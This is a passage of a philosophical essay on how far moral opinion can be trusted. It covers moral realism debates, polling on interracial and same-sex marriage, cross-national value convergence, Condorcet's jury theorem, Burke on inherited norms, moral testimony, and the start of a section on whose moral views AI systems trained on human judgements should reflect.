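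Harman replied in 1986 that passing Sturgeon's test is not enough. If a kettle had not whistled, the water in it would not have boiled, but the whistle did not boil the water. In the same way, wrongness might only accompany the facts that do the explaining. A realist can avoid this problem by saying that the wrongness of burning the cat consists in causing an animal agony for fun. Harman accepted that wrongness could then explain things, because agony can. But the bystander can't observe that wrongness consists in this, so the realist needs some other argument for it. Sturgeon's historical example is also doubtful. Slavery had been terrible for a long time before the British campaign began, and Brown explains the timing mainly by the loss of the American colonies.

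### Williams and Railton on what explains agreement

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams allowed that everyone might one day agree about ethics, but he was interested in why they would. Geologists accepted continental drift after surveys of the ocean floor found matching magnetic stripes on either side of the mid-ocean ridges, and the best explanation of the stripes is that the sea floor is spreading. Williams thought science could aim at an "absolute conception" of the world, one that investigators with quite different senses and interests could share. Creatures without colour vision would have no use for the word "green", but they could agree with us about wavelengths and use them to explain why we see grass as we do.

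He thought agreement about ethics would not have this kind of explanation. If everybody came to share one view of divorce, the causes might include trade, conquest, television or universal human needs, but not the moral truth about divorce. Putnam's observation that human interests shape physics does little to weaken this argument, because interests can determine which questions geologists ask without determining what their magnetometers record.

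Williams did think people could have some moral knowledge. Words such as "coward", "brutal" and "chaste" both describe and judge conduct, and people can apply them wrongly. In a village where everyone values chastity, the neighbours may know who is chaste. But a visitor can understand the word and still decline to live by it, and nothing the neighbours know will convince her that she is missing something. If the villagers begin to wonder whether chastity matters, Williams thought, they may lose the knowledge they had, because they can no longer use the word with confidence. Pragmatists expect reflection to bring people closer to agreement, but in this case it would take away some of what the villagers agreed on.

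Peter Railton's "Moral Realism" (1986) tries to supply the explanation that Harman and Williams thought was missing. Railton starts with what is good for one person. Lonnie, a tourist who feels ill and homesick, craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, so milk would upset his stomach further and clear fluids would help. A fully informed version of Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids, and Railton takes this to mean that they are good for Lonnie, whatever he wants now. This fact can also change his opinions. If he happens to drink something clear and feels better, he may come to want it, and we can explain the change by saying that he found out what was good for him.

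Railton then defined what is morally right as, roughly, what people would approve of if they were fully informed and gave equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. When a society ignores the interests of a large group, the group's members tend to grow discontented. They may refuse to work, riot or organise, and the society may change its rules in response. Over a long period, this could push moral opinion towards taking more people's interests into account, much as feeling better pushes Lonnie towards clear fluids. Railton did not claim that this always happens, since rulers can suppress a group for centuries. The Jamaican revolt of 1831 fits his account well, because it made enslaved people's interests much harder to ignore, and within two years Parliament voted to abolish slavery.

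If Railton is right, moral facts help to explain some moral agreement. His critics mainly object that his definition assumes morality gives everyone's interests equal weight. A planter could accept everything Railton might say about why the revolt happened and still deny that enslaved people's interests count equally. Blunden and Lane found the same assumption in Anderson and Kitcher. Railton's mechanism also works best for groups that can cause trouble, so it gives little reason to expect opinion about animals to improve. Williams thought that a theory of human needs was the only intelligible way to give ethics an objective basis, but he doubted that such a theory would favour one way of life over all others.

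### American opinion since 1958

People cite surveys to support three claims: that moral opinion moves in a steady direction, that societies are coming to agree, and that good reasons cause the movement. Any of these could be true without the others. Plenty of evidence shows steady movement on some questions. The polling company Gallup and the General Social Survey, which the research organisation NORC has run since 1972, have asked Americans for decades about marriage between Black and white people and about same-sex relations.

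| Survey | Opinion | First result | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Approves of marriage between Black and white people | 4% (1958) | 94% (2021) |
| General Social Survey | There should be laws against such marriages (white respondents) | about 39% (1972) | about 10% (2002) |
| Gallup | Gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable | 40% (2001) | 71% (2022), 64% (2025) |
| Gallup | The law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid | 27% (1996) | 71% (2023), 68% (2025) |
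| General Social Survey | Sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are "not wrong at all" | 11% (1973) | about 58% (2018) |

In 1958 Gallup's interviewers asked about marriages between "white and colored people". They later updated the wording, which may explain a few points of the rise in approval, but hardly ninety. Some respondents probably give the answer they think sounds respectable, but behaviour changed too. According to the Pew Research Center, 3 per cent of Americans who married in 1967 chose someone of a different race or ethnicity, compared with 17 per cent of those who married in 2015.

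The wording matters more for same-sex relations, because people can think the law should recognise a marriage they consider immoral. In its moral question, Gallup therefore tells people to set aside whether they think the behaviour should be legal. The General Social Survey offers four answers, from "always wrong" to "not wrong at all". In 1990 only about 13 per cent chose "not wrong at all", so most of the rise happened within one generation.

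The law sometimes changed before opinion did. In 1967 the Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans on interracial marriage. A year later, only 20 per cent of Americans told Gallup they approved of such marriages, and Gallup did not find a majority in favour until the 1990s. By the present-consensus standard, interracial marriage did not become right until about a quarter of a century after the ruling.

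The recent fall in acceptance of same-sex relations came mainly from Republicans. The share of Republicans who called such relations morally acceptable fell from 56 per cent in 2022 to 38 per cent in 2025, when the figure for Democrats was 86 per cent. A few years can't show whether a long trend has ended, but extrapolating from the trend between 2001 and 2022 would not have predicted the fall. A steady trend also need not be an improvement, as the spread of sterilisation laws shows.

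### The belief that morality is declining

Most people think morality is getting worse. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 questions that pollsters had put to about 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of the questions, a majority said that morality had declined, and people were about as likely to say so at the end of the period as at the beginning. Majorities in 59 other countries said the same on most of the questions they were asked.

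If all these people had been right, their reports of their contemporaries' behaviour should have worsened over the decades. Mastroianni and Gilbert checked this with 107 questions that pollsters had asked about 4.5 million people between 1965 and 2020. For example, respondents said whether others had treated them with respect the day before, or whether they had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue during the past year. The answers hardly changed. On average, the survey year explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in them.

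Mastroianni and Gilbert also asked people to rate how kind, honest, nice and good others had been in different years. Participants thought the decline had begun at about the time they were born, and they saw no decline in the forty years before. They also thought that people they had known for years had become better. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear more bad news than good about strangers, while bad memories fade faster than good ones, so the past seems better. This explanation fits both results, though Mastroianni and Gilbert don't claim to have proved it.

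A critic could object that reports about the present are only impressions too. If people expect less respect than their grandparents did, they may say that others treated them respectfully when their grandparents would have complained. This is less of a problem for questions about specific actions, such as whether someone let you go ahead in a queue, because the meaning of those questions has probably not changed.

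The questions were mostly about everyday kindness and honesty, so the answers could stay stable while opinion about marriage changed greatly. Respondents recognised some of those changes. In one set of questions, 59 per cent said the treatment of African Americans had improved, and 50 per cent said the same about gay people.

A general impression that morality has declined is therefore poor evidence that it has. General impressions of progress are also suspect, but for a different reason. People judge earlier opinions by their current ones, so they tend to see almost any changes that led to their current opinions as progress. A country that had gradually come to accept forced sterilisation would probably see that change as progress too.

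### Are countries moving closer together?

Trends in one country can't show whether different societies are coming to agree. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) compared countries using the World Values Survey, which has completed seven rounds of interviews since 1981. Their data covered 406,185 people in 76 countries and 40 questions about values. They converted the answers to each question to a scale from 0 to 1, calculated each country's average, and used the standard deviation of those averages to measure how far apart the countries were.

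Opinions in the countries moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread grew most, by 141 per cent, on whether homosexuality is justifiable, and it grew by 61 per cent on euthanasia. These differences grew mainly because rich Western countries became more tolerant of individual choices while average opinion in Asia and Africa stayed about the same.

Moral opinions in two countries can move in the same direction and still grow further apart. Between 2000 and about 2020, Canada's average score for the justifiability of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 and Hong Kong's from 0.29 to 0.44, so the gap widened by half. Opinions can also move in opposite directions. The share of people who said obedience is an important quality in a child rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan and fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia.

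Neighbouring countries, however, became more alike. Countries with similar wealth had similar values throughout, but the link between geographic closeness and similar values roughly doubled in strength between the first round and the last. Changes in which countries took part do not seem to explain the global result, because Jackson and Medvedev found the same pattern in 33 countries that provided data in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. In that group, most of the divergence had happened by the 2000s.

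Countries' moral views may also grow further apart before they converge. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the odds of a person calling homosexuality justifiable rose worldwide by a factor of about 1.9 every ten years. If the odds rise at this rate in two countries where 20 and 5 per cent of people initially think homosexuality justifiable, the figures after thirty years are 63 and 27 per cent, and the gap has grown from 15 points to about 37. By year sixty the gap has shrunk to 21 points, and by year ninety to 4.

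Nobody knows whether this is happening. The slower divergence in recent years is consistent with it, but the stability of opinion in Asia and Africa and Pakistan's shift towards valuing obedience are not.

If moral opinions failed to converge, that would not show that there are no moral facts. In 2006 the political scientist Jon Miller and two colleagues compared acceptance of evolution in 34 countries. More than 80 per cent of adults in Iceland accepted it, compared with about 40 per cent in the United States and about a quarter in Turkey. Biologists almost everywhere agree about evolution. The usual comparison between ethics and science sets this kind of agreement among trained scientists against moral disagreement among the general public. A fairer comparison would need a group of people whose moral training everyone recognised, but societies disagree about who those people would be.

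In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer rejects the argument from moral agreement to moral facts for another reason. Realists sometimes say that cultures begin with different values and move towards the same ones as they come to recognise moral truths. Sauer thinks people in different cultures and periods have agreed all along, so realists have no convergence to explain. Sauer may be right, and so may Jackson and Medvedev, because people can agree that parents should care for their children and disagree about whether the parents may divorce. But such general agreement will not help anyone decide what the law on divorce should be.

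Societies can also come to agree for reasons unrelated to inquiry. The Indian Penal Code of 1860 made sex between men a crime, and British officials introduced similar laws in many other colonies. People with quite different traditions ended up under nearly the same rule, and many of their descendants came to defend it as their own. Anyone who finds two societies in agreement therefore has to ask how they came to agree. This does not affect Misak's view that convergence is a hope that guides inquiry.

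### Do good reasons move opinion?

Pontus Strimling's group in Stockholm thinks that moral opinions change in large part because of the arguments for and against them, and has tried to predict which opinions will spread. The group borrows from moral foundations theory, in which psychologists sort moral arguments by the concerns they appeal to. Nearly everyone cares about harm, fairness and liberty, but arguments from loyalty, authority and purity appeal mainly to conservatives. An opinion has an "argument advantage" if people can defend it better than its opposite on grounds of harm, fairness and liberty. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* gives same-sex marriage as an example. Its supporters appeal to fairness and its opponents to authority and purity, so opinion changed quickly. Opinion on euthanasia has moved more slowly because both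 sides have powerful arguments.

The group also has a mathematical model. A share *q* of the population are liberals and the rest are conservatives. Let *l* be the share of liberals who hold the advantaged opinion and *c* the share of conservatives, so that *p* = *ql* + (1 − *q*)*c* is the share of everyone. In each period, a person has a small chance *d* of hearing an argument from somebody at random. If a conservative disagrees with the speaker, the argument changes her mind with probability *s*, whichever side it supports. A liberal changes her mind with the same probability *s* when the argument supports the advantaged opinion, but only with probability (1 − *a*)*s* when it opposes it. The size of the advantage is *a*, a number above 0 and at most 1. In each period the shares then change by these amounts:

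- Liberals: *ds*[(1 − *l*)*p* − (1 − *a*)*l*(1 − *p*)]
- Conservatives: *dsq*(*l* − *c*)

Suppose that half of each group holds the advantaged opinion, the groups are equally large and *a* is one half. Then the liberal share rises by *ds*/8 and the conservative share stays the same. Once more than half of liberals hold the advantaged opinion, conservatives hear that side more often and begin to adopt it. In this model, conservatives respond only to how often they hear each side, not to the quality of the arguments.

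The group first tested the theory in 2019 on 44 years of American polls. Opinions with stronger links to harm and fairness gained support among both liberals and conservatives, and the stronger the link, the faster they gained it. For the global study of 2025, Strimling and colleagues asked 965 people in Greece and the United States which arguments could support each side of 33 moral issues. They compared the resulting scores with changes in opinion across 94 societies and found a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The scores predicted change better in societies whose members rely more on harm and fairness.

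The theory was wrong about whether legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. Fairness arguments favour equal rights, but support for them fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising immigration may have made people worry about its consequences. Acceptance of parents beating their children also rose slightly in the 35 countries with data, although harm arguments clearly count against it.

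Predicting future opinion is a stricter test, because researchers can't adjust a theory to fit results they haven't seen. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) published forecasts before the General Social Survey released its next results. They got the direction of change right on 68 per cent of 60 questions, when guessing would give about 50 per cent. Their typical error was about 5.4 percentage points, only slightly better than the 5.7 points from assuming no change, and no better than extending past trends. Their success rate rose to 76 per cent when they left out 14 questions related to the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol, but they chose to do this afterwards. The pandemic also made the test harder, since the survey moved online and its response rate fell from 60 to 17 per cent.

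Republicans' recent change of mind about same-sex relations is a further problem. In the model, the share of conservatives who accept a position cannot fall while it is below the share of liberals who do, yet acceptance among Republicans fell by 18 points when it was already far below acceptance among Democrats. Republicans do not correspond exactly to the model's conservatives, and Strimling could treat the fall as the temporary effect of a political campaign. That may be true, but the theory will be hard to test if its supporters can explain every reversal this way.

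In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) tested the theory's main assumption directly by giving 375 people arguments about nine moral issues. As they expected, harm and fairness arguments could sway people of all political views, while arguments from authority, loyalty and purity could sway conservatives. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation between trends. But Strimling took part in all of these studies, so a replication by researchers with no stake in the theory would be stronger evidence than another test by the same group.

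The long trends may also have causes other than arguments. As more gay people came out, many Americans discovered that a friend or a brother was gay. Some may have changed their minds for that reason and picked up the fairness arguments afterwards. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* describes research by Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues, who found that people debating women's control over their own bodies often use harm arguments strategically rather than sincerely. Strimling's theory is compatible with this, because an insincere argument may still persuade listeners. But an opinion could then spread because its supporters found an effective way to argue for it, whatever their real reasons were.

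Strimling told Nautilus that the process can't work unless people are discussing the issues. If he is right, governments that suppress discussion can delay changes in opinion, which may be one reason why opinions in different countries have not moved together.

Even if arguments cause much of the change, they may not be good ones. Strimling and colleagues asked people whether an argument from harm could support an opinion, but not whether the harm was real. In 1927 supporters of sterilisation could appeal to the suffering of future children, and opponents could appeal to Carrie Buck's liberty. It is hard to say which side would have had the argument advantage, but that advantage would not have depended on whether Buck was really feebleminded.

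## How much should anyone defer to current moral opinion?

A moral opinion can spread because its supporters argue persuasively, whether or not their arguments are sound. Its popularity doesn't make it correct but may still be evidence that it is, just as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever without causing one. The strength of that evidence depends on how people came to hold the opinion.

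### Why laypeople trust scientists

Most people who believe that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers have not checked the evidence themselves. They rightly defer to doctors. Hospitals in many countries have tested the claim on different patients, so one laboratory's mistake would probably not have survived. Scientists can also earn recognition by proving their colleagues wrong. When other doctors dismissed the bacterial explanation, the Australian doctor Barry Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria in 1984 and gave himself gastritis. He shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2005. Finally, laypeople can tell roughly who the experts are, partly because the experts' treatments work.

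These reasons apply only partly to morals. People who grow up in one country learn their morals from similar parents, schools and newspapers, so agreement among a thousand of them does not amount to a thousand independent judgments. Agreement between societies that have had little contact is better evidence.

Moral dissenters have also fared worse than Marshall. Quakers in Pennsylvania disowned Benjamin Lay in 1738 after he denounced the slaveholders among them, and a mob in Illinois killed the abolitionist editor Elijah Lovejoy in 1837. King won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1964, but in a 1966 Gallup poll 63 per cent of Americans viewed him unfavourably. Where dissenters are treated this way, some people who doubt a norm will keep quiet, and the consensus will look firmer than it is.

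Deference makes most sense for the factual parts of a moral question. A layperson can defer to crime researchers about whether hanging deters thieves and still make up her own mind about what thieves deserve.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Even without experts, a large number of ordinary people can be a good guide. Condorcet, who wanted to abolish slavery very gradually, proved a theorem about this in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two answers, one of which is correct whatever the group decides. Each member has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, *p* is more than one half, and the members' judgements are independent. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. For an odd number *n* of people, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of

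C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. With three people who are each right 55 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.55³, or about 0.17. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 0.41. The majority is therefore right about 57 per cent of the time, slightly more often than one person alone.

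| Group | Majority is right if each person is right 55% of the time | Majority is right if each person is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 55% | 45% |
| 3 people | 57% | 43% |
| 101 people | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 people | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 101 people who take their opinions from five independent sources | 59% | 41% |

The majority of a large group is very reliable if each member is slightly more likely to be right than a coin toss, and very unreliable if each is slightly less likely. In the last row, however, the 101 people follow five sources, with about twenty people to each, and each source is right 55 or 45 per cent of the time. The majority is right only when at least three of the sources are, so the group is no more reliable than a committee of five.

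People can lose their independence without copying one another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, a secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other's votes, but they may still have heard the same witnesses or learned the same concepts. If the evidence they share is misleading, they will tend to make the same mistake. Suppose the shared evidence makes each person 65 per cent likely to be right on seven questions out of ten, and 35 per cent likely on the other three. Each person will be right 56 per cent of the time on average. The majority of a very large group will be right about 70 per cent of the time and never more, because it will be wrong nearly every time the evidence misleads.

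The theorem also requires a correct answer that exists before the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this doesn't require moral realism, since an earlier agreement within the society could determine the answer. But on the present-consensus standard, the majority's settled view is correct by definition, so there is no independent answer for the majority to get right. Anyone who cites the wisdom of crowds to defend current opinion must therefore reject that standard.

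### When the majority profits

In the slave-owning village imagined earlier, the 101 free adults all live better because of slavery. Suppose this gives each of them only a 45 per cent chance of being right about whether slavery is permissible. The majority then has only a 16 per cent chance of being right, and that chance would be lower in a bigger village. A visitor who knew these figures should believe the opposite of whatever the majority said.

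She wouldn't know how often the villagers were right. If she thought 55 per cent of the time and 45 per cent of the time were equally likely, she would learn nothing from their vote, because the two possibilities cancel out. Being unable to tell whether her neighbours are biased is enough reason for her to stop relying on them.

Bias usually pushes people towards one answer. If a villager would call slavery permissible whether or not it was, his opinion is no more informative than the vote of a juror who acquits everyone. What people say against their own interest is more informative. In 1791 Robert Carter, one of the richest planters in Virginia, began to free more than 450 enslaved people. His opinion of slavery was better evidence than the opinions of many neighbours who kept people enslaved, because he lost a fortune by acting on it.

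Slaveholders could reply that enslaved people were biased too, since they would have wanted freedom whatever the moral truth was. That is a reason not to settle the matter by counting enslaved people's votes either. But it doesn't affect what they could report about whippings and the sale of children, and the villagers' votes didn't reflect that information.

The same test applies to practices that most people accept now. Nearly everyone in a rich country buys cheap meat or clothes, so their agreement that this is permissible is weak evidence that it is. Most people have much less to gain from thinking that parents may not starve their children, so their agreement about that deserves more weight.

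### Wrongs that nobody has noticed

The philosopher Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives two arguments that his own society is probably committing some terrible wrong without knowing it. He means a serious wrong that has very many victims and for which many members of the society share responsibility.

Williams's first argument is an induction from the past. Nearly every earlier society oppressed people for their race, sex or religion, fought unnecessary wars or tortured prisoners, and many of those responsible sincerely thought they were behaving well. The Romans were proud of abolishing human sacrifice while they owned slaves and crucified people. Williams's parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, so if present values are right, his is the first generation to find them obvious. He thinks it would be naive to assume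 that this generation happens to be the one that got everything right.

The second argument rests on the many ways a society can go wrong. It may be mistaken about who matters morally, how severely to punish people or how much it owes to the poor abroad, and it can err in either direction. If human foetuses matter as much as adults, the United States permits about a million killings a year. If pigs are even a hundredth as conscious as people, and the wrongness of killing an animal is proportional to its consciousness, slaughtering a hundred million pigs a year is as bad as killing a million people. If neither foetuses nor pigs matter, perhaps the culture wrongly pressures hundreds of thousands of women a year to give up their plans and raise children they had not meant to have.

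Suppose a society accepts 20 practices, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being permissible. The chance that all 20 are permissible is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Evan Williams uses 15 practices, which gives 46 per cent, and he considers his figures conservative. So someone can have good reason to accept each practice and still expect at least one to be wrong, just as an author can believe every sentence in her book and still expect a reader to find a mistake.

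One objection to the induction is that it relies on our own moral standards to show that past societies were wrong, yet it is supposed to make us doubt those standards. This objection doesn't help anyone who wants to trust current opinion, because if our standards are right, most societies have made terrible moral mistakes, and if they are badly wrong, we are making one now.

A better objection is that most groups in a modern democracy can publish their complaints and vote, while enslaved Romans could do neither. Physicists no longer expect their best theories to fail as badly as Aristotle's did, and perhaps moral errors have become smaller too. The objection is a good reason to think the induction overstates the danger, but it applies only to wrongs whose victims can complain and vote. Animals, very young children and people not yet born can't do either, and prisoners and foreigners can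 complain but usually can't vote. If a modern democracy is committing a great wrong, its victims are probably in one of these groups.

The calculation is less secure than the induction because it assumes that the risks are independent. If the 20 practices fall into four groups of five, and the practices in each group are either all permissible or all wrong, the chance that all 20 are permissible rises to 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. Such groups are likely. If animals matter as much as people, for example, then farming them, hunting them and testing drugs on them may all be wrong for the same reason. Williams replies that other errors exclude each other, since a court can't punish the same crime both too harshly and too leniently. That would make it more likely that at least one practice is wrong. Without knowing how the risks are related, we can say only that the chance that every practice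 is permissible is between 0 and 95 per cent.

The 95 per cent figure is also an assumption. If a person is 99 per cent sure that each practice is permissible, the chance that all 20 are permissible is about 82 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure that none of 20 independent practices is wrong, she would have to be about 99.7 per cent sure of each one. Hardly anybody has such good grounds for her views about prison, meat and foreign aid.

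Williams writes for moral realists and says that someone could avoid his argument by denying moral facts. Pragmatists who don't call themselves realists can't easily avoid it this way, because the end-of-inquiry standard still allows for unnoticed wrongs. These are practices that people would condemn if they inquired further, and a society could have many of them.

Since nobody knows which practice is the bad one, Williams recommends that societies learn faster and stay able to change. He praises laws that expire unless legislators renew them. He criticises an amendment to the US Constitution, passed by Congress in 1861 but never ratified, that would have stopped the federal government from ever abolishing slavery. He is also willing to consider sacrifices on the scale of a war if they would speed up progress. These include giving up privacy so that researchers can collect more data, and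 spending less on relieving the suffering of the old and dying. He admits that such measures might be wrong. A conservative would say that these proposals are a reason to be careful with arguments like his.

### The case for inherited norms

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), the politician Edmund Burke wrote that each man's stock of reason is small and that people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages." He thought long experience had shaped customs and institutions in ways that nobody could reconstruct by reasoning, so a custom might be valuable even if its defenders couldn't say why. He also thought a state joins the living to the dead and the unborn, so it can't be dissolved at will like a partnership in the pepper trade.

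Burke sometimes opposed those in power. He sympathised with the American colonists and led the corruption prosecution of Warren Hastings, the former head of the East India Company's government in Bengal. But he thought the French revolutionaries were tearing down institutions they didn't understand, and he predicted that a popular general would become their master. Revolutionary courts sentenced about 17,000 people to death in 1793 and 1794, and Napoleon seized power in 1799.

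The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives a good modern example of Burke's point in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter manioc, a root that many people in the Amazon eat, contains chemicals that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in Colombia scrape, grate, wash and boil it over several days, and most of them can't explain why every step is necessary. A clever woman might notice that boiling alone removes the bitter taste and skip the other steps to save work. Her family would feel well for years while the remaining cyanide slowly poisoned them. The Portuguese took manioc to Africa without the whole process, and some Africans still suffer from cyanide poisoning.

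Moral norms may contain knowledge of this kind. People who abolish a custom because they see no use for it might not discover its use until much later. Reformers who were certain of their theories, including supporters of compulsory sterilisation, have also done some of the worst harm in modern history. Soviet officials who thought they knew better than peasants how to farm forced the peasants into collectives, and more than five million people died in the famine of 1932–33.

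In the manioc example, however, families who skipped steps fell ill themselves, so the careful method could win out over many generations. A norm that hurts the weak can last for centuries without benefiting most of the people who follow it. For hundreds of years, Chinese families crippled their daughters by binding their feet. The custom's long survival showed only that no family could easily give it up alone, because each feared that a girl with natural feet would not find a husband. In the 1890s reformers began to organise families who promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet, and in many places the custom disappeared within a generation or two.

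Sauer accepts that people understand their institutions too poorly to redesign them all at once, but he denies that this favours conservatives. He argues that returning to an old custom in new circumstances is also social engineering, and that people already tend to overestimate the downsides of change. He concludes that reform should go step by step.

This is sensible advice for most reforms, but going slowly can be terrible for the people waiting. In 1792 Burke sent the minister Henry Dundas a plan he had drafted to regulate the slave trade and slavery and gradually end both. That year Dundas persuaded the House of Commons to add the word "gradually" to a motion to abolish the trade. British ships carried several hundred thousand more Africans across the Atlantic before the trade ended in 1807. Sugar planters might have needed time to adjust, but nobody was likely to find a hidden benefit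 of the slave trade that justified transporting them.

Burke's argument is therefore strongest when a norm is old, when any harm it does falls on the people who follow it, and when abolishing it would be hard to undo. Even then, it is mainly an argument about what to do rather than what to believe. For example, a Tukanoan woman can keep soaking her manioc for the full time even if she doubts that the last day is necessary.

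### Taking someone else's word

Deferring to a whole society is different from deferring to one person whose judgement seems good. Philosophers call the second moral testimony, and many find something wrong with it. In "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. There would be nothing odd about taking her friend's word on whether a train was running.

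Hills thinks Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong but doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it to anyone or work out what to think about leather. LaFollette's account of habit supports Hills. A good person notices when someone needs help, and Eleanor can't learn to notice such things by being told a conclusion.

This gives Eleanor a reason to ask her friend more questions, but she shouldn't ignore the answer in the meantime. Sometimes another person is better placed to judge. Karen Jones's "Second-Hand Moral Knowledge" (1999) describes a young man in a shared house who can't see why the women he lives with find some would-be housemates sexist or racist. He has rarely been treated that way himself, so he has good reason to take the women's word for it before he can recognise sexism and racism on his own. Moral testimony deserves most trust when the speaker has relevant experience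 that the listener lacks, especially if the speaker gains nothing by being believed.

It is harder to say whether there are moral experts. Peter Singer argued in "Moral Experts" (1972) that moral philosophers have an advantage because they are trained to spot bad arguments and have time to think. But their training hasn't led them to agree on a theory. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about a third favoured each of the three main kinds of theory, which judge acts by consequences, duties or virtues. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order of a set of moral puzzles affected philosophers' answers about as much as other people's.

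Philosophers don't clearly behave better either. In a study by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014), 60 per cent of ethics professors said it was morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, a figure not clearly different from that for other professors. This is weak evidence about whether the ethicists were right, since people often fail to do what they think they should. Their opinion may even be more credible because it went against their own eating habits.

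Sauer also notes that physicists believe many things laypeople find baffling, whereas moral philosophers have discovered hardly anything that other people didn't already know or learn at about the same time. When philosophers defend surprising conclusions, such as that all borders should be open, they usually start from values most people share and disagree with others about what follows. A layperson can therefore check much of a philosopher's argument herself, which she could seldom do with a physicist's. She should take philosophers seriously when they find a flaw in her reasoning, but she has no comparable reason to accept their verdicts unexamined.

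### Doubting a norm and breaking it

A person can doubt a norm and still follow it, because people act on all their beliefs together. Someone may believe that a norm is probably mistaken and also that breaking it would be dangerous if she were wrong, and obeying it for now fits both beliefs. Pragmatists can therefore accept such cases, even though Peirce described belief as a habit that shapes action and LaFollette says that someone who has kind thoughts but never acts kindly is not kind.

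A person needs very little justification to doubt a widely accepted moral norm, because doubt alone hurts nobody and she can easily change her mind. It is usually enough that most people benefit from the norm, that nobody has heard from those it harms, or that she has met an argument against it that she can't answer.

Even someone who means to go along with the majority should usually voice her doubts first, because doing so can help the majority. In Condorcet's theorem, a person who reports her own judgement makes the group more reliable if she is more likely to be right than a coin toss, but repeating the majority's opinion adds nothing. A committee will therefore learn more if its members write down their views before they hear each other's.

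How much justification a person needs before acting against current moral opinion depends mostly on who will be harmed if she is wrong. If her society permits something that she suspects is wrong, she can often stop doing it and bear the burden herself. A modest chance that pigs matter a great deal is a good enough reason for most people in rich countries to give up bacon. But abstaining can also harm others. If parents doubt that they should vaccinate their children and so don't, they put both their own and other people's children at risk.

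A person needs far stronger grounds to break a social rule that protects others than to argue against it. A surgeon might become convinced, by an argument in which she can find no mistake, that she should secretly kill one patient and use his organs to save five. Nearly everyone thinks this would be murder. She may publish the argument, but she should not act on it, because she is much more likely to have missed something than they are and she could never undo the killing.

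Waiting can do irreversible harm as well. In September 1858 slave catchers seized John Price, who had escaped from Kentucky and was living in Oberlin, Ohio. The Fugitive Slave Act required citizens to help return him. Instead, a crowd from Oberlin and a neighbouring town took him from the hotel where his captors were holding him, and he was soon on his way to Canada. The rescuers had strong justification for breaking the law. Price had shown that he wanted to be free by running away, and he would have been back in slavery within days. The rescuers killed nobody, and some of them went to jail for it.

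A year later John Brown led an armed raid on the federal arsenal at Harpers Ferry, Virginia, hoping to start a slave uprising. The first person his men killed was Heyward Shepherd, a free Black railway porter. Brown was as right about slavery as the Oberlin rescuers were. But he also needed good grounds for thinking that the raid would free people. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, had warned him that he was walking into a trap.

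## Whose moral views should an AI system reflect?

Individuals decide for themselves how far to go along with current moral opinion, but a company that builds a chatbot has to decide for millions of users at once. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, so the model reproduces attitudes that are common in the text. Paid raters then compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind that raters prefer. Many developers also write rules and train the model to follow them. Researchers use "alignment" for this work of making a system's behaviour fit intended values or instructions.

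Each stage brings in somebody's moral views. If one answer calls eating meat a personal choice and another calls it cruel, a rater has to prefer one. Silence also reflects a moral view, since a chatbot that supplies a bacon recipe without comment treats eating bacon as acceptable.

Americans seem to hold two opinions on whether it is wrong to eat meat from factory farms, where many animals live closely confined indoors, so the question is a good one for comparing the proposals. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group sympathetic to animals, 49 per cent of American adults supported a ban on factory farming. In 2023 only 4 per cent told Gallup they were vegetarian and 1 per cent that they were vegan. Even if all of those people supported the ban, more than four in ten adults would like to ban farms whose meat they probably eat. Many may not realise that they eat it, since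 three-quarters of the Sentience Institute's respondents said they usually bought products from humanely treated animals.

### Learning from people's judgements

The most direct approach is to train a system to predict people's moral judgements. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI did this with Delphi, which they put online in October 2021. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes how they gathered 1.7 million judgements by paid online workers from existing datasets. Nearly nine-tenths came from one dataset, whose makers took situations from sources such as the advice column *Dear Abby* and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers then trained a language model with 11 billion parameters to reproduce the judgements.

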